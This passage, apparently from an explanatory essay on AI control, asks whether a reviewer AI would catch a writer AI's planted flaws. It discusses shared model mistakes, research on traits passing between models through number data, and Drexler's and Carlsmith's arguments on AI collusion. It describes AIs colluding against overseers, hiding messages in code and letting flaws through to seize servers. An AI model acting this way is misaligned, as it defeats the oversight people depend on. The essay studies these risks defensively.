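Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models from different developers and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. A company that needs capable reviewers would therefore be using the ones least likely to catch what the others miss. However, the models in both studies date from early 2025 or before, and answering exam questions differs from reviewing code. The company could measure the overlap itself by planting flaws and counting how many get past all its reviewers.

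Shared mistakes are not evidence of shared aims. Two models might give the same wrong answer about chemistry because they learned from the same textbooks, yet have different aims. Whether aims also spread from one model to another is a separate question.

### Traits that pass from one model to another

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can acquire a trait from another model through data that seems unrelated to that trait. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experimental design. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it is sometimes much more likely to name the cat.

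If the company trains its reviewer on the writer's output, the reviewer could pick up some of the writer's traits even if the staff read every line of the training data and found nothing wrong.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. In one experiment, a student model trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher model mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers, compared with about 9% before training. This happened only when the test began with the same standing instructions as the training. With no instructions, the figure was about 13%. The effect also disappeared when they retrained all of the student's parameters instead of using LoRA, a method that uses less compute by training only a small add-on.

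*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find the effect with full retraining, in a very small model. Tang and colleagues also tested whether the teacher and student must be the same model. Cloud and colleagues had found no transfer between models that started from different random parameters, which suggested that a company could avoid the problem by using an unrelated model.

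Tang and colleagues compared each student with students trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait. When the teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, typically by about 35 percentage points. The effect was much weaker but still present when the two came from different model families, with 14% of students exceeding everyone in the comparison group, typically by 2.5 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), by contrast, reports no transfer in either direction between two larger models from different families, for any of three animals.

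The evidence so far suggests that the company would be much safer with a reviewer from a different model family than with a copy of the writer. It should also avoid training the reviewer on the writer's output. Even a reviewer from a different family may not fully protect the company, since Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between families through ordinary text instead of numbers.

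Testing the reviewer for the writer's known faults might not be enough either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports experiments on preferences for animals, cities and colours, using data that included numbers and computer code. Students often acquired related preferences too, and these sometimes grew more than the preference the teacher held. If harmful traits spread the same way, a reviewer could pass a test for the writer's fault and still have a similar one.

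These experiments show that two AIs can come to share a preference without anyone intending it or being able to see it in the data. A fondness for wolves is very different from a secret plan to take over a company's servers, but the result makes it harder to assume that a reviewer and a writer with related training have independent aims.

### Whether different AIs would work together

The reviewer and the writer might decide to help each other even if they have different aims. Drexler argues that people can readily prevent AI systems from colluding, even superintelligent ones. Critics have objected that dividing an AI's work among separate services either loses what makes the AI intelligent or leaves one service so capable that it poses the whole alignment problem by itself. Drexler replies that his argument about collusion doesn't assume any limit on the systems' intelligence.

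Drexler argues that diversity makes secret cooperation among AI systems harder to maintain, since every system that could expose it has to cooperate. People can choose systems that differ in their training, knowledge and tasks, and can limit what the systems remember and whom they can communicate with. For important work, Drexler recommends "open agencies", in which people guide many AIs with different roles, instead of relying on one opaque agent.

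Suppose each of 20 AIs has a 10% chance of exposing a plot. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them exposes it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If they are copies that always decide alike, the chance is 90%. Drexler's case therefore depends on the AIs making their choices independently, just as the case for more reviewers depends on the reviewers making their mistakes independently.

Different aims also make collusion harder to arrange. The reviewer would have to expect to gain more from what the writer would do with the servers than from reporting the flaw. If their aims differ, the writer would have to offer the reviewer something in return. It probably couldn't provide this until its plan had succeeded, so the reviewer would have to rely on a promise from an AI that was deceiving its own developers.

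Carlsmith agrees that measures against collusion could help. At their best, he thinks, they could make it considerably harder for a superintelligence to go rogue, because it would have to collude with its AI overseers without communicating, succeed on the first attempt, and use a method that other AIs had failed to find when asked to search for one. But he doesn't think people should rely on such measures, since recognising a superintelligence's ways of colluding would itself take superhuman help that people could trust.

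Some of Drexler's measures avoid part of this difficulty because nobody has to recognise the plot. A reviewer that has no memory, sees only the code and can answer only "allow" or "block" has little opportunity to bargain, whatever it is thinking. In Carlsmith's prison analogy, it is closer to a bar than to a guard. But the AI that writes the code could hide a message in it, and two AIs that reason alike might be able to coordinate without one.

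Step 4 is therefore too strict for AIs whose tricks people can still largely anticipate. A company that plants convincing flaws, limits what a reviewer can gain by letting a flaw through, and uses reviewers with different origins has some assurance that doesn't depend on the reviewers' motives. With a superintelligence, the company would have to know that the AI couldn't recognise the tests, had little to gain from cheating, and couldn't reach an understanding with the other reviewers. To judge what a superintelligence can do, the staff would probably need help from an AI they already trusted.
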